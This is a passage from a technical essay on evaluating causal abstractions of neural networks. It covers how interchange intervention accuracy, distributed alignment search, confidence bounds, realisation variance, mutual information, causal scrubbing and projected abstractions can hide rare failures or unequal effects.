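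Averages are popular partly because they can be estimated by sampling. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) define a Causal Abstraction Error of this kind. To compute one form, they draw a high-level intervention, then a realisation of it, then a context, and combine the errors over many draws. They also intervene on low-level variables that the abstraction map leaves out, to check that these are irrelevant. They compared over thirty measures on ten simulated systems, each with an accepted explanation and deliberately broken alternatives. Only causal measures that included this check on omitted variables reliably separated valid explanations from broken ones. The Causal Abstraction Error passed every test, and it could converge with as few as 30 sampled interventions.

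Thirty draws may be enough to catch an explanation that fails often, but they are too few to reliably catch a bad realisation that occurs once in a hundred interventions. The chance that 30 independent draws all miss it is 0.99^30, or about 74%, and when they do, the estimated average error and the largest error in the sample are both 0. It takes 299 draws to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. For a realisation that occurs once in a million interventions, it takes about three million. A researcher who has drawn fewer samples than that can report a low average error but has no basis for calling it a worst case.

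## Pooled experiments: what interchange intervention accuracy averages over

When researchers test a high-level model of a neural network, the sampled average they usually report is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define it as a proportion over all combinations of base and source in a given set of inputs. For n inputs and one high-level variable,

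IIA = (number of pairs (b, s) for which N(b, s) = H(b, s)) / n².

N(b, s) is the network's output on the base b after the swap from the source s. H(b, s) is the high-level model's output on b when the variable is set to the value it has on s. If the high-level model has several variables, each can take its value from a different source, and the average then runs over every combination of a base with several sources. Large input sets have too many combinations to run, so researchers estimate the proportion in the full set from a sample.

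One minus IIA is an average abstraction error. The distance is 0 if the two outputs are the same and 1 if they differ. Geiger and colleagues accordingly equate IIA with an "on average" form of approximate abstraction. Grouping the sources by the high-level value j that they supply gives

1 − IIA = Σ P(j) P(b) P(i | j) e(b, i), summing over j, b and i.

For a fixed j, the sum over b and i is the error that Beckers and colleagues compute for one high-level intervention in their full-average distance. They then take the largest of these errors, whereas IIA averages them. The intervention distribution P(i | j) comes from the data, because each realisation is weighted by the share of inputs that produce it. Testing the same network on a different mix of inputs can therefore give a different IIA.

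### What the average merges

The small Boolean network described earlier has only eight possible inputs, so we can calculate the accuracy exactly over all 64 combinations of base and source. The alignment under test maps the pair (p, q) to S, which is 1 if A or B is 1. But the output also depends on r, a second copy of B that the swap doesn't change. The network matches the high-level model in 60 of the 64 combinations.

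| Pairs | Number | Failures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 4 | 93.75% |
| Source sets S to 0 | 16 | 0 | 100% |
| Source sets S to 1 | 48 | 4 | 91.7% |
| Source puts (0, 1) into the pair | 16 | 4 | 75% |
| Source puts (0, 1) into the pair, and base has B = 0 and C = 1 | 4 | 4 | 0% |

The table, read from the bottom up, shows how averaging hides the failure. The swap never works with the realisation (0, 1) and a base where B is 0 and C is 1. Averaging over all contexts raises the accuracy for (0, 1) to 75%. Averaging over the three realisations of S = 1 as well brings the overall accuracy to 91.7%, and including the swaps that set S to 0, which has only one realisation, brings it to 93.75%.

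A pooled score can still limit how large the average error of a single realisation is. In the table, the realisation (0, 1) comes from a quarter of the sources, so by the α/p bound its average error is at most .0625/.25 = .25, which is its actual error.

### Pairs that an idle unit would pass

In many pairs, the high-level model predicts that the swap will leave the network's output unchanged. In the Boolean example this happens in 52 of the 64 pairs, either because C is 0 in the base, which makes the output 0 whatever S is, or because the base and the source have the same value of S. An alignment that assigns S to a unit with no effect on the output passes all 52 of these pairs, because swapping that unit's value never changes the output, and so it gets an IIA of 81.25%.

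Adding more pairs of this kind raises the score further. Suppose A and B remain fair coins, but C is 1 in only a tenth of inputs. The network's weights, the alignment and the failure are all unchanged, but the IIA of (p, q) rises from 93.75% to 98.75%.

| Pairs in the test | IIA of (p, q) | IIA of an idle unit |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 12 whose predicted output differs from the unchanged output | 83.3% | 0% |
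| All 64 | 93.75% | 81.25% |
| Random pairs, C = 1 in one input in ten | 98.75% | 96.25% |
| Random pairs, C = 1 in one input in a hundred | 99.9% | 99.6% |

More generally, if a share u of the pairs has this property and the network passes all of them, then IIA = u + (1 − u)a, where a is the accuracy on the other pairs. With u = .9 and a = .6, IIA is 96%.

Pairs in which the predicted output equals the base's own output can't distinguish a working alignment from an idle one, but they can reveal a swap that does damage. In two of the four failures in the Boolean example, the base has A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1, the source has A = 0 and B = 1, and the output drops from 1 to 0 when it should stay at 1. These pairs are therefore worth keeping, but their accuracy should be reported on a separate line. The score of an idle unit is also easy to report, because it is just the share of such pairs and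 can be computed without running a swap.

### How distributed alignment search chooses what to swap

The alignment above assigns a variable to whole units, as researchers did before 2023. Geiger and colleagues show how this can fail in a network that computes "x₁ and x₂". Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes both inputs, and the output is true if the units sum to more than 1.8. Suppose we claim that the first unit carries x₁, and take (0, 1) as the base, which sets the second unit to .94. The source (1, 0) sets the first unit to .94, and the output is true, as the high-level model predicts. The source (1, 1) has the same x₁, so the prediction is the same, but it sets the first unit to only .60, and the output is false.

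These two realisations of x₁ = 1 have different effects because the alignment is wrong. If we undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate and redo the rotation, both sources supply exactly 1 and all the predictions are correct.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a suitable rotation for a larger network, where nobody knows it in advance:

1. Train the network on its task, then freeze its weights.
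2. Draw a base and a source, and use the high-level model to compute the output that should follow the swap.
3. Choose a layer and a number of dimensions, k. Run the network on both inputs and multiply each input's activations at that layer by a rotation matrix.
4. Replace k of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's, rotate back, and run the rest of the network.
5. Compare the output with the one from step 2, using a loss called cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the desired output a low probability.
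6. Adjust the rotation matrix by gradient descent to reduce the loss, and repeat with further pairs.

The k coordinates define the subspace of the activations that the alignment assigns to the variable. Only the rotation changes during the search, so a high score can't come from retraining the network. However, the loss is a sum over pairs, just as IIA is an average over them, so the search can select a subspace that fails for a rare realisation if that subspace does better on common ones.

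Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a small network they had trained to compare two pairs of objects and answer "true" if both pairs matched or neither did. The high-level model first decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two answers. In the first layer, DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 1.00, while the best alignment from a brute-force search over groups of neurons scored .60. An alignment restricted to whole neurons but otherwise as close as possible to the learned one scored .73. These scores come from the best of three runs, on the same pairs that DAS trained on. Alignments in the third layer scored about .50, which suggests that an idle unit would have passed about half the pairs, so an easy pair set doesn't explain the perfect score.

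A second experiment used BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ by a single word. DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 1.00 for whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". But a second learned rotation split this subspace almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The network had apparently stored both words rather than a single fact about entailment. "Entails" therefore had many realisations, and the perfect score means that all the tested ones led to the predicted answer. In the object-matching network, the same procedure failed to recover the identity of an object from the subspace for "match".

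### Which realisations the sources supply

A source can supply only states that the network reaches on some input. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, make this restriction precise by comparing two conditions, both of which assign each high-level variable a separate group of low-level variables. Constructive abstraction, introduced by Beckers and Halpern, requires the two models to agree however the variables in a group are set. Interchange abstraction is weaker. Lorenz and Tull show that it requires exactly the same agreement, but only when each group's values are ones that some input produces. They introduce it because it may not be possible in practice to check arbitrary settings.

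Constructive abstraction can cover far more low-level settings than interchange abstraction. One of their examples of constructive abstraction is a petition with 99 voters, where the high-level model keeps only the number of "yes" votes in each of three groups of 33. A group can reach 16 "yes" votes in more than a billion ways, and constructive abstraction covers all of them. If the voters' circumstances made two neighbours always vote alike, interchange abstraction would leave out every pattern in which they disagreed.

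Those patterns would do no harm in the petition, because only the totals matter there. But untested states do matter after a small change to the Boolean network. Suppose the pair (q, r) carries B, and an added rule makes the output 1 whenever q and r disagree. Both units copy B, so they agree on every input and after any swap that copies both from one source. The IIA for B is 100%. But if someone sets q to 1 and r to 0 by hand when A and C are 0, the output is 1, while the high-level model gives 0 for either value of B, and no choice of base and source would reveal this mismatch.

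The restriction applies only to the part being swapped, so the state of the whole layer can still be new. In the original alignment, the failure occurs when q is 1 and r is 0. No input produces this combination, but a swap can, because it changes q and leaves r alone. Interchange interventions therefore create some states that the network never reaches on its own and miss others. Both kinds may be irrelevant to explaining the network's ordinary behaviour, but they matter to anyone who plans to change its activations directly, because the changed activations may not match those from any source input.

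An actual experiment covers less than interchange abstraction does because it uses a finite set of inputs. A realisation that the network reaches only on inputs outside that set has zero weight in IIA.

### Equal accuracy, unequal effects

IIA also discards the size of an effect. A language model gives each possible next word a score, and the usual test checks only whether the word the high-level model predicts comes out ahead. Suppose the log odds of the predicted word against the original one are −2 before a swap. A swap that raises them by 4 and one that raises them by 12 both put the predicted word ahead, so each counts as one success.

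In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) measured how often this matters by comparing subspaces learned by DAS with whole-state patching, which copies the entire state at a location from the source and involves no learning. At the last state before the output, which they call the readout, whole-state patching has exactly the same effect on the log odds as replacing the entire input. In 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, patching a single direction trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect than patching the whole state, even though a direction is only part of the state. The median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times that of the whole state, depending on the model.

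Copying part of the difference between the source and base states can change the output more than copying all of it, if the rest of the difference has the opposite effect. In the two-dimensional example, the source state differs from the base state by (1, 0), and the log odds rise by 1 for every unit of movement along either axis. Copying the whole difference therefore raises them by 1. Copying only its component along the learned direction, which is 22.5 degrees from the first axis, moves the state by about (.854, .354) and raises them by about 1.21. The component at right angles to that direction has an effect of about −.21, so the two effects add up to 1. The learned component has a larger effect than the whole difference because it also moves the state along the second axis, where the source and base states don't differ.

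Cross-entropy rewards this because it keeps falling as the desired word becomes more probable. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, from the same starting points, its effect differed from that target by a median of 3.0%. They conclude that the excess comes largely from the training objective. The intervention does affect the output under both objectives, but the size of the effect depends on which one is used.

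Accuracy captures only some of this. Of the 1,103 readout cases with an excess, the learned direction was significantly more accurate than the whole state in 555 and significantly less accurate in 13. In 317 cases, both were right on every test pair. Inside the network, Tanyel and Ayvaz found another 322 locations where both had perfect accuracy but the learned direction had a significantly larger effect. They report these counts descriptively, without a formal test.

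Two interventions can therefore both score 100% and still have clearly different effects. The comparison here is between a part and a whole rather than two realisations of one value, so it doesn't establish that realisations differ in these networks. But IIA applies the same threshold to realisations, so it doesn't distinguish one that raises the log odds to .1 from one that raises them to 10. The threshold can also exaggerate a small difference, by counting log odds of −.01 as a failure and .01 as a success. Recording the log odds, which the network computes anyway, avoids both problems.

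Swapping the learned subspace can also have a large effect where swapping the whole state has little. In one model reading a film review, copying the whole state at a verb in layer 10 had 9% of the effect of replacing the input, while copying only the direction learned by DAS had 86%. A high IIA at such a location shows that a swap there can control the output, but not that the network normally uses that location to do so. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Sutter and colleagues (2025) show that sufficiently flexible alignments can reach high IIA, which makes the claim of causal abstraction vacuous unless something constrains the alignment.

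### Confidence bounds on a mean

Researchers often report IIA as a single number after checking the results as they came in and choosing when to stop. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for this repeated checking, which gives them more chances to stop when the estimate is favourable by chance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value simultaneously with a stated probability, such as 95%. The experimenter can then check the results after every swap and stop at any time.

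Asiaee certifies the mean of a score between 0 and 1, taken over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. If the score is 1 when the two models' outputs agree and 0 when they don't, this mean is IIA.

The simpler of his two constructions uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample mean is likely to be from the true mean. If the result is checked only once, after n swaps, the 95% interval is the sample mean ± √(ln 40 / (2n)), or ± .019 for n = 5,000. To allow for a check after every swap, he divides the 5% error probability among all sample sizes, which widens the interval at n = 5,000 to ± .046.

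The other construction uses an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against a candidate value m of the mean. If m is correct, the gambler's capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The interval contains every m for which the capital is still below 20. It shrinks quickly when the scores vary little, as they do when nearly every swap succeeds.

Asiaee tried both methods on a network that classifies handwritten digits, and on smaller versions of it that kept only some of the 512 units in one layer. Each test swapped a random subset of the kept units between two images and compared the predictions of the two networks. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the version that kept the 256 most variable units had an estimated accuracy of .990. The gambling method certified an accuracy of at least .90 after 64 tests, while the Hoeffding method needed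 1,141. When the chance was 50%, the estimate for this version fell to .689, and none of the reduced networks reached .90. A likely reason is that swapping a tenth of the units often leaves the prediction unchanged, which would make many of the 10% tests easy to pass, like the pairs that an idle unit passes. A certificate for one intervention distribution is little evidence of accuracy under another, and Asiaee recommends reporting several.

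His method also lets the experimenter search for failures. Some tests are drawn from the stated distribution and the rest from a rule that favours suspected weak points. Each result is then weighted by its probability under the stated distribution divided by its probability under the mixture of the two. If the rule supplies 30% of the tests, no weight exceeds 1/.7, or about 1.43, so no single test can dominate. The weights keep the estimate unbiased, but they also mean that a failure counts only in proportion to its probability under the stated distribution, however hard the experimenter looked for it. A rare failure therefore barely changes the certified mean and needs to be reported separately.

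Searching for failures brought little benefit in the experiments. A rule that learned from past failures took a median of 118 tests to show that a poor abstraction had an accuracy below .70, while random sampling took 88. To certify a good abstraction, the rule took a median of 3,800 tests and random sampling took 1,217. With only five runs of each, the first comparison is close to a tie, but the second favours random sampling more clearly.

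The score has to be bounded, so graded effects have to be clipped. Asiaee measures the share of a behaviour that a patch restores and records anything above 100% as 100%. A learned direction with three times the effect of the whole state would therefore get the same score as a patch that restored the behaviour exactly. Replacing a 0/1 score with a clipped one wouldn't reveal the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz found.

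A tight bound on the mean implies uniformity only when the mean error is small compared with the probability of the realisation in question. An IIA interval of .989 to .991 fits both systems compared earlier, the one with a single bad realisation in a hundred and the one whose failures are spread evenly. Further sampling narrows the interval but does not distinguish the two systems.

Asiaee says that his method estimates a chosen quantity and can't establish whether that quantity captures the mechanism of interest. But an experimenter can choose quantities that come closer to uniformity by dividing the realisations into groups and certifying each group's accuracy. This requires many more swaps. With a sample size fixed in advance, 59 random swaps without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the overall failure rate is below 5%. Showing the same for each of 100 groups at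 once takes 149 swaps per group, all without a failure, or 14,900 in total, if the error probability is divided equally among the groups, a correction that Asiaee suggests for scans over many components. Each group's score is still an average over the realisations and contexts in that group.

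## Comparing realisations with one another: variance, information and same-value swaps

Abstraction error and IIA compare each outcome with a high-level model's prediction, so a poor score can mean that the realisations produce different outcomes or that the model predicts the wrong value. Comparing the realisations with one another separates these two problems, and separates them exactly when the outcome is numerical.

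Take a single context and a high-level intervention j. Write y(i) for the outcome when realisation i implements j, h for the model's prediction, and ȳ for the average of y(i) under the intervention distribution. Then

Σ P(i | j) (y(i) − h)² = (ȳ − h)² + Σ P(i | j) (y(i) − ȳ)², summing over i.

The left side is the mean squared error of the prediction. On the right, the first term is the squared error of the average effect (the squared bias), and the second is the variance across realisations. Averaging the second term over contexts gives the realisation variance.

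In version 2 of the cholesterol example, both mixes carry a risk of .3. A model that predicts .5 has a mean squared error of .04, all of it bias. In version 1, with equally common mixes and risks of .1 and .8, a model that predicts .45 has an error of .1225, all of it variance. A better prediction can remove only the bias, so the realisation variance is the lowest mean squared error that any high-level model can reach with the same variables and intervention distribution.

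The variance also equals half the average squared difference between the effects of two independently drawn realisations, so a researcher can compute it without knowing what the high-level model predicts, as long as it's clear which low-level states count as the same value. But it is still an average, so rare exceptions add little to it. In the earlier system, where one realisation in a hundred has the opposite effect to the others, the variance is only .01 × .99, or .0099.

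### Sources in rows, bases in columns

For a neural network, we can lay the outcomes out in a table. Each row is a source, each column is a base, and all the sources have the same high-level value. Each cell holds the outcome of one swap, which we can write as

y(s, b) = overall average + source effect + base effect + interaction.

The source effect is the average of row s minus the overall average, and the base effect is the average of column b minus the overall average. The interaction is what remains of a cell's outcome after subtracting the overall average and both effects, so it is specific to that combination of source and base. This decomposition is called a two-way analysis of variance. In a full table with equal weights, the variance across all cells is the sum of the average squared source effect, the average squared base effect and the average squared interaction.

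Realisation variance is the variance within a column, averaged over columns. Within a column the overall average and the base effect are constant, so cells differ only through their source effects and interactions. The interactions in each row add up to zero, so the cross-terms cancel, and

realisation variance = source part + interaction part.

The base part doesn't count, because outcomes are allowed to differ between contexts.

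Suppose ten sources and ten bases give 100 swaps, of which 90 succeed, and each success scores 1 and each failure 0. The ten failures can be distributed very differently across the sources and bases.

| Where the failures fall | Source part | Base part | Interaction part | Realisation variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each source fails on a different base | 0 | 0 | .09 | .09 |
| One source fails on every base | .09 | 0 | 0 | .09 |
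| One base fails with every source | 0 | .09 | 0 | 0 |

The success rate is 90% in all three cases. If one source fails with every base, the high-level value probably covers two different things, and splitting it might help. If the failures are scattered, all ten sources have the same average success of 90%, so those averages alone would not reveal the problem. Realisation variance reflects both of these problems but can't distinguish them, so it is worth reporting the source part as well. If one base fails with every source, the realisations agree perfectly, and the problem is in how the network or the high-level model treats that context.

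The small Boolean network from earlier has a mixture of these patterns. Its output should be 1 when S and C are both 1, and the tested alignment assigns S to the pair (p, q). With the three realisations of S = 1 as rows, the eight possible inputs as bases, and the output recorded instead of success, the total variance is .243. The base part is .188, mostly because C also affects the output. The source part is .014 and the interaction part is .042, so the realisation variance is .056. Three quarters of it is interaction, because the realisation (0, 1) gives a different output from the others only when the base has B = 0 and C = 1.

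Success scores can hide differences between outputs. Suppose that the base that fails with every source produces a different wrong word each time. Every failure scores 0, so the realisation variance of the success score is 0, although no two sources have the same effect on that base. For a categorical outcome, such as a word, an alternative measure is half the probability that two independently drawn sources give different outputs on the same base. This equals the realisation variance when the outcome is always 0 or 1. With the ten different wrong words, it averages .045 over the ten bases, instead of 0.

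### Sampling noise

A full table soon takes a lot of compute, since 1,000 sources and 1,000 bases make a million swaps. If each source is tested on only a few bases, the row averages will differ by chance. Suppose every source would succeed on 90% of all bases, and each is tested on five bases drawn at random. About 59% of the sources will then score 100%, 33% will score 80%, and most of the rest will score 60%. The variance of these scores is .09/5, or .018, even though the true variance between sources is zero.

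We can correct for this by subtracting the variance that the row averages would have by chance alone from their observed variance. The chance variance is the variance of the outcomes within each row, averaged over the rows and divided by the number of bases per source. The subtraction leaves an estimate of the source part. The within-row variance and the observed variance of the row averages both need the usual sample correction, which divides by one less than the number of observations. In the example, the expected result is .018 − .018 = 0. The estimate from a particular sample can be negative, in which case the sample gives no evidence of a source part.

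This correction recovers the source part but not the realisation variance. If each source is run on its own set of bases, differences within a row could come from the bases or from interactions, and the data can't separate the two. Running at least two sources on the same base avoids this problem. Half the squared difference between their outcomes, averaged over many bases, estimates the realisation variance without any correction, as long as the network gives the same output each time a swap is repeated. Drawing a new base and a new source for every pair is enough to estimate IIA, but not the source part or the realisation variance.

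### Information about the realisation

Variance needs numbers, but the outcome may be a word, a diagnosis or an action. The alternative is to measure how much the outcome depends on the realisation in bits. The entropy of an outcome is a standard measure of how uncertain it is. If the outcome occurs with probability p, its entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 when it is certain and 1 bit when it is a fair coin flip. With the high-level variable set to a given value,

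information = entropy of the outcome − average entropy of the outcome once the realisation is known.

This is the mutual information between the realisation and the outcome. It is zero exactly when every realisation in use gives the same distribution of outcomes.

Suppose a high-level value has two equally likely realisations, one producing the outcome with probability .9 and the other with probability .5. Given only the high-level value, the outcome has probability .7 and an entropy of .881 bit. Given the realisation as well, the entropy is .469 bit for the first and 1 bit for the second, or .735 on average. Knowing the realisation therefore reduces the entropy by .147 bit on average, about a sixth of the uncertainty that the high-level value leaves. Because the two realisations are equally likely, this reduction equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their outcome distributions, the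 same measure used earlier to compare a system with a model of it.

Information, like variance, depends on whether the context is held fixed. In the ten-by-ten tables, with the base held fixed, the source gives .47 bit of information about success if the failures are scattered or if one source fails everywhere, and 0 if one base does. If we first pool each source's results over the bases, the figure for scattered failures drops to 0, as the source part of the variance does, and the other two stay the same. Pooling also hides the effect of the switch in the example with the fair coin, where the outcome is 1 if the two differ. If both switch positions are equally likely, the position gives a full bit of information about the outcome when the coin is known and none when it isn't.

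Like the Jensen-Shannon distance, the measure does not reflect how far apart the outcomes are. Its estimates from small samples are also too high on average. With ten trials of each of 100 identical realisations that succeed half the time, the estimated information averages about .08 bit, although the true value is 0. A researcher should therefore compare the estimate with the values obtained after shuffling the realisation labels.

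Philosophers have used nearly the same quantity to ask whether a high-level cause can do anything that its realisers can't. In *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, Gebharter and Eronen (2023) define the information that a low-level cause gives about an effect once the high-level cause is known. This is the measure above, averaged over the values of the high-level cause. They weight the realisers by how often each occurs without intervention, which is one choice of intervention distribution, and divide by the uncertainty that the high-level cause leaves. When the result is zero, the low-level detail is conditionally irrelevant in Woodward's sense.

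In one of their examples, a high-level cause has two values, each with two realisers, and all four realisers are equally common. The realisers of one value produce the effect with probabilities .5 and .8, and both realisers of the other produce it with probability .2. From their figures, the high-level cause provides about .156 bit of information about the effect, and the low-level cause about .192 bit. The difference, about .037 bit when calculated from the unrounded values, is the information the realiser adds once we know the high-level value. The high-level description therefore keeps about four fifths of the causal information, which seems more useful to know than that realisation independence fails.

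Gebharter and Eronen put more weight on the failure. They call a causal relation realisation-insensitive only if every realiser gives exactly the same probabilities, and they argue that this is rare, because a mental state might cause another with probability .7 under one realiser and .69 under another. They are probably right to expect many such cases in something as complicated as the brain, but if these two realisers are equally common, knowing which one is present gives, on average, less than a ten-thousandth of a bit of information about the effect. Their example refutes exact insensitivity but is hardly an objection to approximate insensitivity. They also raise a more serious worry, that another cause may change the probability for one realiser and not the other, so that realisers which agree in one context differ in another.

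Their paper is mainly about proportionality, the idea that a good cause contains all the detail that matters to its effect and no more. They measure it by how close the relation between cause and effect is to one-to-one. In the example with four realisers, the high-level cause is more proportional than the low-level one, even though its realisers differ in their effects, because the low-level cause has extra values that make no difference to the effect. Proportionality therefore can't serve as a measure of realisation independence, since needless detail at the low level can outweigh a real difference between realisers. On the information measure, a high-level cause never scores higher than its realisers, and the scores are equal exactly when the realisers add no information about the effect.

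Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, argues that autonomy comes in degrees because, given the high-level facts, some low-level details may still matter while others don't. Mutual information can express this because it can be split into parts. If a realisation consists of two details, the information it adds is the information from one detail plus whatever the other adds once the first is known. If nearly all of a given .15 bit came from a single detail, one could add that detail to the high-level model.

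### Same-value swaps and causal scrubbing

A same-value swap is an interchange intervention whose base and source inputs have the same value of the high-level variable. The base already contains one realisation of that value, and the swap replaces it with another. If the output changes, the two realisations have different effects in that context. The test requires only a way to tell which inputs share a value, not a prediction about what the variable does.

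The best-known test built on such swaps dates from 2022. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, from an AI safety organisation, treats a hypothesis about a network as a claim about which activations one can replace without changing the network's behaviour. In outline, the test works as follows:

1. State what each part of the network computes, and which parts don't matter.
2. Replace the activation of each part that matters with its activation on another input, chosen at random from those that agree on whatever the part supposedly computes.
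3. Replace the activations of the remaining parts with those from any random input.
4. Check how well the network still performs its task.

Redwood Research applied this to a small language model that continues patterns from earlier in a text, and to a network that judges whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. They measured the percentage of loss recovered, which is 100% if the altered network does as well as the original and 0% if it does only as well as a baseline whose outputs are unrelated to the inputs. Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on artificial systems whose workings they knew. The method accurately identified true hypotheses and could measure how wrong a false one was, although they describe limitations. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, placed causal scrubbing within the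 general theory of causal abstraction.

An idle unit passes every same-value swap because it never changes the output, while the pair (p, q) passes only 38 of the Boolean network's 40 combinations of base and source that agree on S. Same-value swaps alone would therefore make the idle unit look like the better candidate for carrying S. Realisation variance and the information measure have the same problem, since both are zero for an idle unit. A researcher should report all three next to the effect of *changing* the value, which is also zero for an idle unit.

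Causal scrubbing partly avoids this through step 3. Suppose someone claims that the idle unit carries S and that p, q and r don't matter. The test then copies p, q and r from a random input, which may have a different value of S, and the output stays the same in only 81% of cases. The claim fails because the test has scrambled the units that carry S. But if someone starts with a correct hypothesis and adds that the idle unit also carries S, the outputs don't change and the enlarged hypothesis passes. So causal scrubbing can show that a hypothesis has left something out, but not that every unit it includes affects the output.

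Same-value swaps also cover fewer contexts than the source-by-base table. For example, the realisation (0, 1) fails on bases with B = 0 and C = 1. If A = 1 in such a base, then S = 1, and a same-value swap can reveal the failure. If A = 0, then S = 0, so no same-value swap puts (0, 1) into that base. Comparing realisations there requires running two swaps on the base, from different sources with S = 1, and comparing the results.

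An average loss can also hide opposite changes. If replacing an activation raises the loss by 1 on half the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average doesn't change and the hypothesis gets a perfect score, even though every swap had an effect. Averaging the squared changes would give 1 instead of 0. *interpretability science*, a blog post about testing such hypotheses, suggests handling this cancellation with random effects, a statistical method that estimates how much groups of observations deviate from the overall average. The source and base parts above are estimates of this kind. The post adds that the result would still be a single number, which can't be interpreted without a reference to compare it with.

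### Treating a high-level intervention as a distribution

If the realisations of a value differ in their effects, we can still keep the variable and define the effect of setting it as an average over them. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* develops this into a full theory. Xia and Bareinboim call the high-level models defined this way projected abstractions, which exist even when the abstract invariance condition fails.

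Their main example has two insurers, two cheap plans (1 and 2) and one expensive plan (3). A claim succeeds with probability .9 under plans 1 and 3, and .1 under plan 2. Insurer A has four customers on plan 1 for every one on plan 2, while insurer B has the reverse. The high-level model records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive, so "set the plan to cheap" has two realisations with very different effects.

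The construction has three steps:

1. Split the plan into a visible part (cheap or expensive) and a hidden part (which of the cheap plans).
2. Treat the hidden part as a background variable, and draw it with the frequency that each plan has among the cheap plans of the same insurer.
3. Rewrite the equation for claims so that it combines the two parts to recover the plan, and then works as before.

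Setting the plan to cheap now gives a success probability of .8 × .9 + .2 × .1 = .74 for customers of insurer A, and .26 for customers of insurer B. Xia and Bareinboim prove that a model built this way agrees with the low-level model on every observational, interventional and counterfactual question that can be stated in high-level terms, provided "cheap" always stands for this random draw.

In Rischel and Weichwald's terms, the construction picks an intervention kernel for which the error after mixing is zero, but it does not make the realisations any more alike. For either insurer, the variance of the success probability across the two cheap plans is about .10, and knowing which plan a customer has provides about .36 bit of information. A projected abstraction should therefore come with one of these figures, because the .74 alone looks exactly like the effect of a variable with perfect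 realisation independence.

The lost detail also changes the causal graph. In the low-level model, the insurer affects a claim only through the plan. In the projected model, the insurer also has a direct arrow to the claim, because it helps to determine which cheap plan a customer gets. Xia and Bareinboim give rules for adding such arrows, some of which represent unobserved common causes, and prove that the resulting graph is the smallest one that is always valid. However, the extra arrows can make it impossible to work out a causal effect from the available data.

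They considered several other ways to interpret "cheap". One is to take the most or least favourable plan, but people asking about cheap plans are unlikely to mean that. Another is to give each customer the cheap plan they would have had anyway, but this doesn't cover customers who would have bought the expensive plan, and it depends on information that researchers usually can't observe once they have intervened. A third is to use the overall frequencies of the two plans, but then the answer for a known customer of insurer A would not take the insurer into account. Their own choice also needs an adjustment when the relevant cause is unrecorded. If a dataset lists each customer's hospital but not the insurer that determined it, a formula that used only the recorded causes of the plan would give the same answer for both hospitals. The general definition therefore also conditions on some unobserved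 common causes. They accept that other definitions may suit some uses better.

Two experiments with images of handwritten digits test the theory. In one, each image is red or blue and light or dark. Odd digits are red with probability .9 and even digits with probability .1. Blue images are light with probability .7 and red images with probability .3. A label reports the colour and is wrong one time in ten. The high-level model keeps only whether the image is light or dark, and the task is to predict the probability of the label "red" if someone makes the image of a 0 light. These settings give a correct answer of about .14. For an odd digit it would be .74, because a light image of an odd digit is usually red.

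Xia and Bareinboim trained three neural models, with ten trials of each. The first used the ordinary high-level graph, in which the digit affects the label only through the shade, so it had to give the same answer for every digit and never learned the correct one. The second, whose graph had the extra arrow, improved with more data. The third, trained on the full images, also improved but had a larger error, presumably because it had far more to learn. When data are limited, averaging over realisations can therefore be more accurate than modelling all the detail, as long as the graph accounts for what the average leaves out.

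The other experiment generated images. Digit and colour were again correlated, and the models had to draw, for example, a 0 in the colour that an image would have had as a 5. An earlier method by the same researchers, which compresses each image and then reconstructs it, did this well with a 16-dimensional representation and badly with one bit. A projected version, which draws the missing detail at random from the learned distribution, produced good images even with one bit. In a further comparison using 1 to 256 bits, the older method improved with size while the projected one was equally good throughout. These visual comparisons show that the model learned which realisations go with each value, but not that those realisations have similar effects, which is very unlikely with a one-bit representation.

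All of this depends on the distribution of realisations staying the same. If insurer A moves a tenth of its cheap-plan customers from plan 1 to plan 2, the effect of a cheap plan there falls from .74 to .66, and if it adopts insurer B's mix, the effect falls to .26, even though neither plan has changed. The overall effect of setting the plan to cheap also depends on how customers are divided between the insurers. It is .596 with 70% of customers at insurer A and .5 with 50%. If odd and even digits exchanged their colours, the right answer for a light 0 would rise from .14 to .74, but a model trained before the exchange would still predict .14.

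If the realisations' outcomes differ by at most D, moving a share t of the probability from some realisations to others changes the average by at most tD. In the insurance example D is .8, so moving a tenth of the customers can change the effect by up to .08, which is what happened. If D is .01, even a complete change of mix changes the average by at most .01. An average effect is therefore safe to carry over to a new setting if the mix stays nearly the same or the realisations have nearly equal effects. The second condition is often easier to check in a neural network, where a researcher can run the swaps but doesn't know what inputs the network will receive later.

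Kroeger, Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Learning Invariances for Causal Abstraction Inference*, object that projected abstractions require extra assumptions about the distribution and allow fewer effects to be worked out from data. They prefer to merge only states that are known to have the same effect. For example, if rotating an image never changes the outcome, a representation can ignore rotation and still satisfy realisation independence exactly. This knowledge has to come from outside the data, and which states can be merged depends on the outcome. In their example, merging an image of an animal with a rotated copy is harmless if the label distinguishes cats from dogs, but not if it records whether the animal is lying on its side.

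## Experiments that map failures across inputs

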